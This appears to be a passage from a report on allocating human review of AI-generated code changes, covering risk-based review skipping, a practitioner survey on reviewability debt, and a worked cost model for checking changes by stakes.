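Code that falls under financial-reporting rules does not qualify for RADAR. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Their median review time was 35% shorter than that of changes reviewed by people.

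This doesn't show that skipping human review makes code safer, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would have less than a tenth of the flagged group's incident rate, even if both groups got the same review. They would still contain 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

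According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), the main danger of such sorting is that a high-risk change that the system labels low-risk may bypass careful review. A team could estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of the changes that would normally skip review.

Other tools predict how much work a change will give reviewers, not how risky it is. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used features such as size and file type to rank agent-written pull requests by expected reviews and comments. The top 20% of the ranking included 69% of the pull requests that turned out to need a lot of effort. Predicting the exact amount of effort is harder. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), early signals explained only 20% of the variation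 in the number of review comments. Neither measure counts defects, so a tiny but dangerous change to a login system could rank near the bottom.

### Who bears the cost of review?

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about AI-authored pull requests. The table shows how many would probably accept a change without asking for more explanation if it passes automated tests.

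| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The type of change mattered more to respondents than whether a human or an AI wrote it. They were far more willing to accept AI-written cleanup than human-written security code. The differences between the columns probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and mentioned additional human explanation.

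Rahman and colleagues argue that AI makes code easier to write but can leave reviewers to work out what it is for, whether it works and who will maintain it. They call this leftover work "reviewability debt". One respondent complained of changes that take an hour to review but save the author ten minutes. About 65% of respondents were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request if its description was vague or generic, and 51% if it changed behaviour without adding tests.

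The survey measures opinions, not hours, but simple arithmetic supports asking authors to do more, especially when several people will review a draft. If an author spends ten minutes explaining and testing a change, and this saves each reviewer 15 minutes, the team saves five minutes with one reviewer and 20 with two.

Respondents also suggested rules for particular types of change. Of the 171 usable suggestions, a third were to require evidence suited to the change, such as a performance test or a plan for undoing a database update, and 15% were to send certain changes to a responsible specialist.

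### A worked allocation

Suppose AI agents write 1,000 code changes a week for a large software team, and 5% of the changes in each category are defective. Each human check takes ten minutes. As in the earlier example, a reader finds 90% of the easy half of the defects and 30% of the hard half, and a tester has the opposite strengths.

The team sorts the changes by how much staff time an escaped error would cost.

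| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Documentation | Internal tools | Payment code |
| Changes per week | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Cost of an escaped error | 120 minutes | 500 minutes | 4,000 minutes |
| Human checks | One reader for a random 5% | One reader | One reader and one tester |
| Minutes of checking | 350 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Errors that escape | 34 | 5 | 0.2 |
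| Minutes lost to those errors | about 4,070 | 2,500 | 700 |

The stopping rule described earlier determines the number of checks. One reader takes 333 minutes per error caught, which is too much for documentation but worthwhile for internal tools. Adding a tester takes 606 minutes per additional error caught, which is worthwhile only for payment code. If the team had no testers, the rule would justify four readers for each payment change, but more errors would escape than with one reader and one tester.

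Under this allocation, checking and escaped errors together take up about 11,100 minutes a week, compared with about 18,200 if one reader checked every change. Nearly twice as many errors get through, 39 instead of 20, but most are in documentation, and the 39 do slightly less harm in total than the 20 would.

These totals count only staff time, and they leave out queue time, false alarms and the time needed to fix errors that reviewers catch. If an error in payment code could cost customers money, the team should add that loss, which might justify a third check.

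The team checks a random sample of documentation changes to detect whether the AI is getting worse. The errors caught would not justify the effort on their own. At the assumed error rate, reviewers would find about one defective change a week in the sample. If they found three a week for a month or two, the true rate would probably be around 14%, which is high enough to make checking every documentation change worthwhile.

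The allocation also depends heavily on sorting changes correctly. If the team wrongly labelled five of the 50 payment changes as documentation, the expected loss from errors in payment code would rise from 700 to about 1,600 minutes a week. A fixed rule can prevent many of these mistakes, for example by treating any change to a payment file as high stakes, regardless of its size or description.
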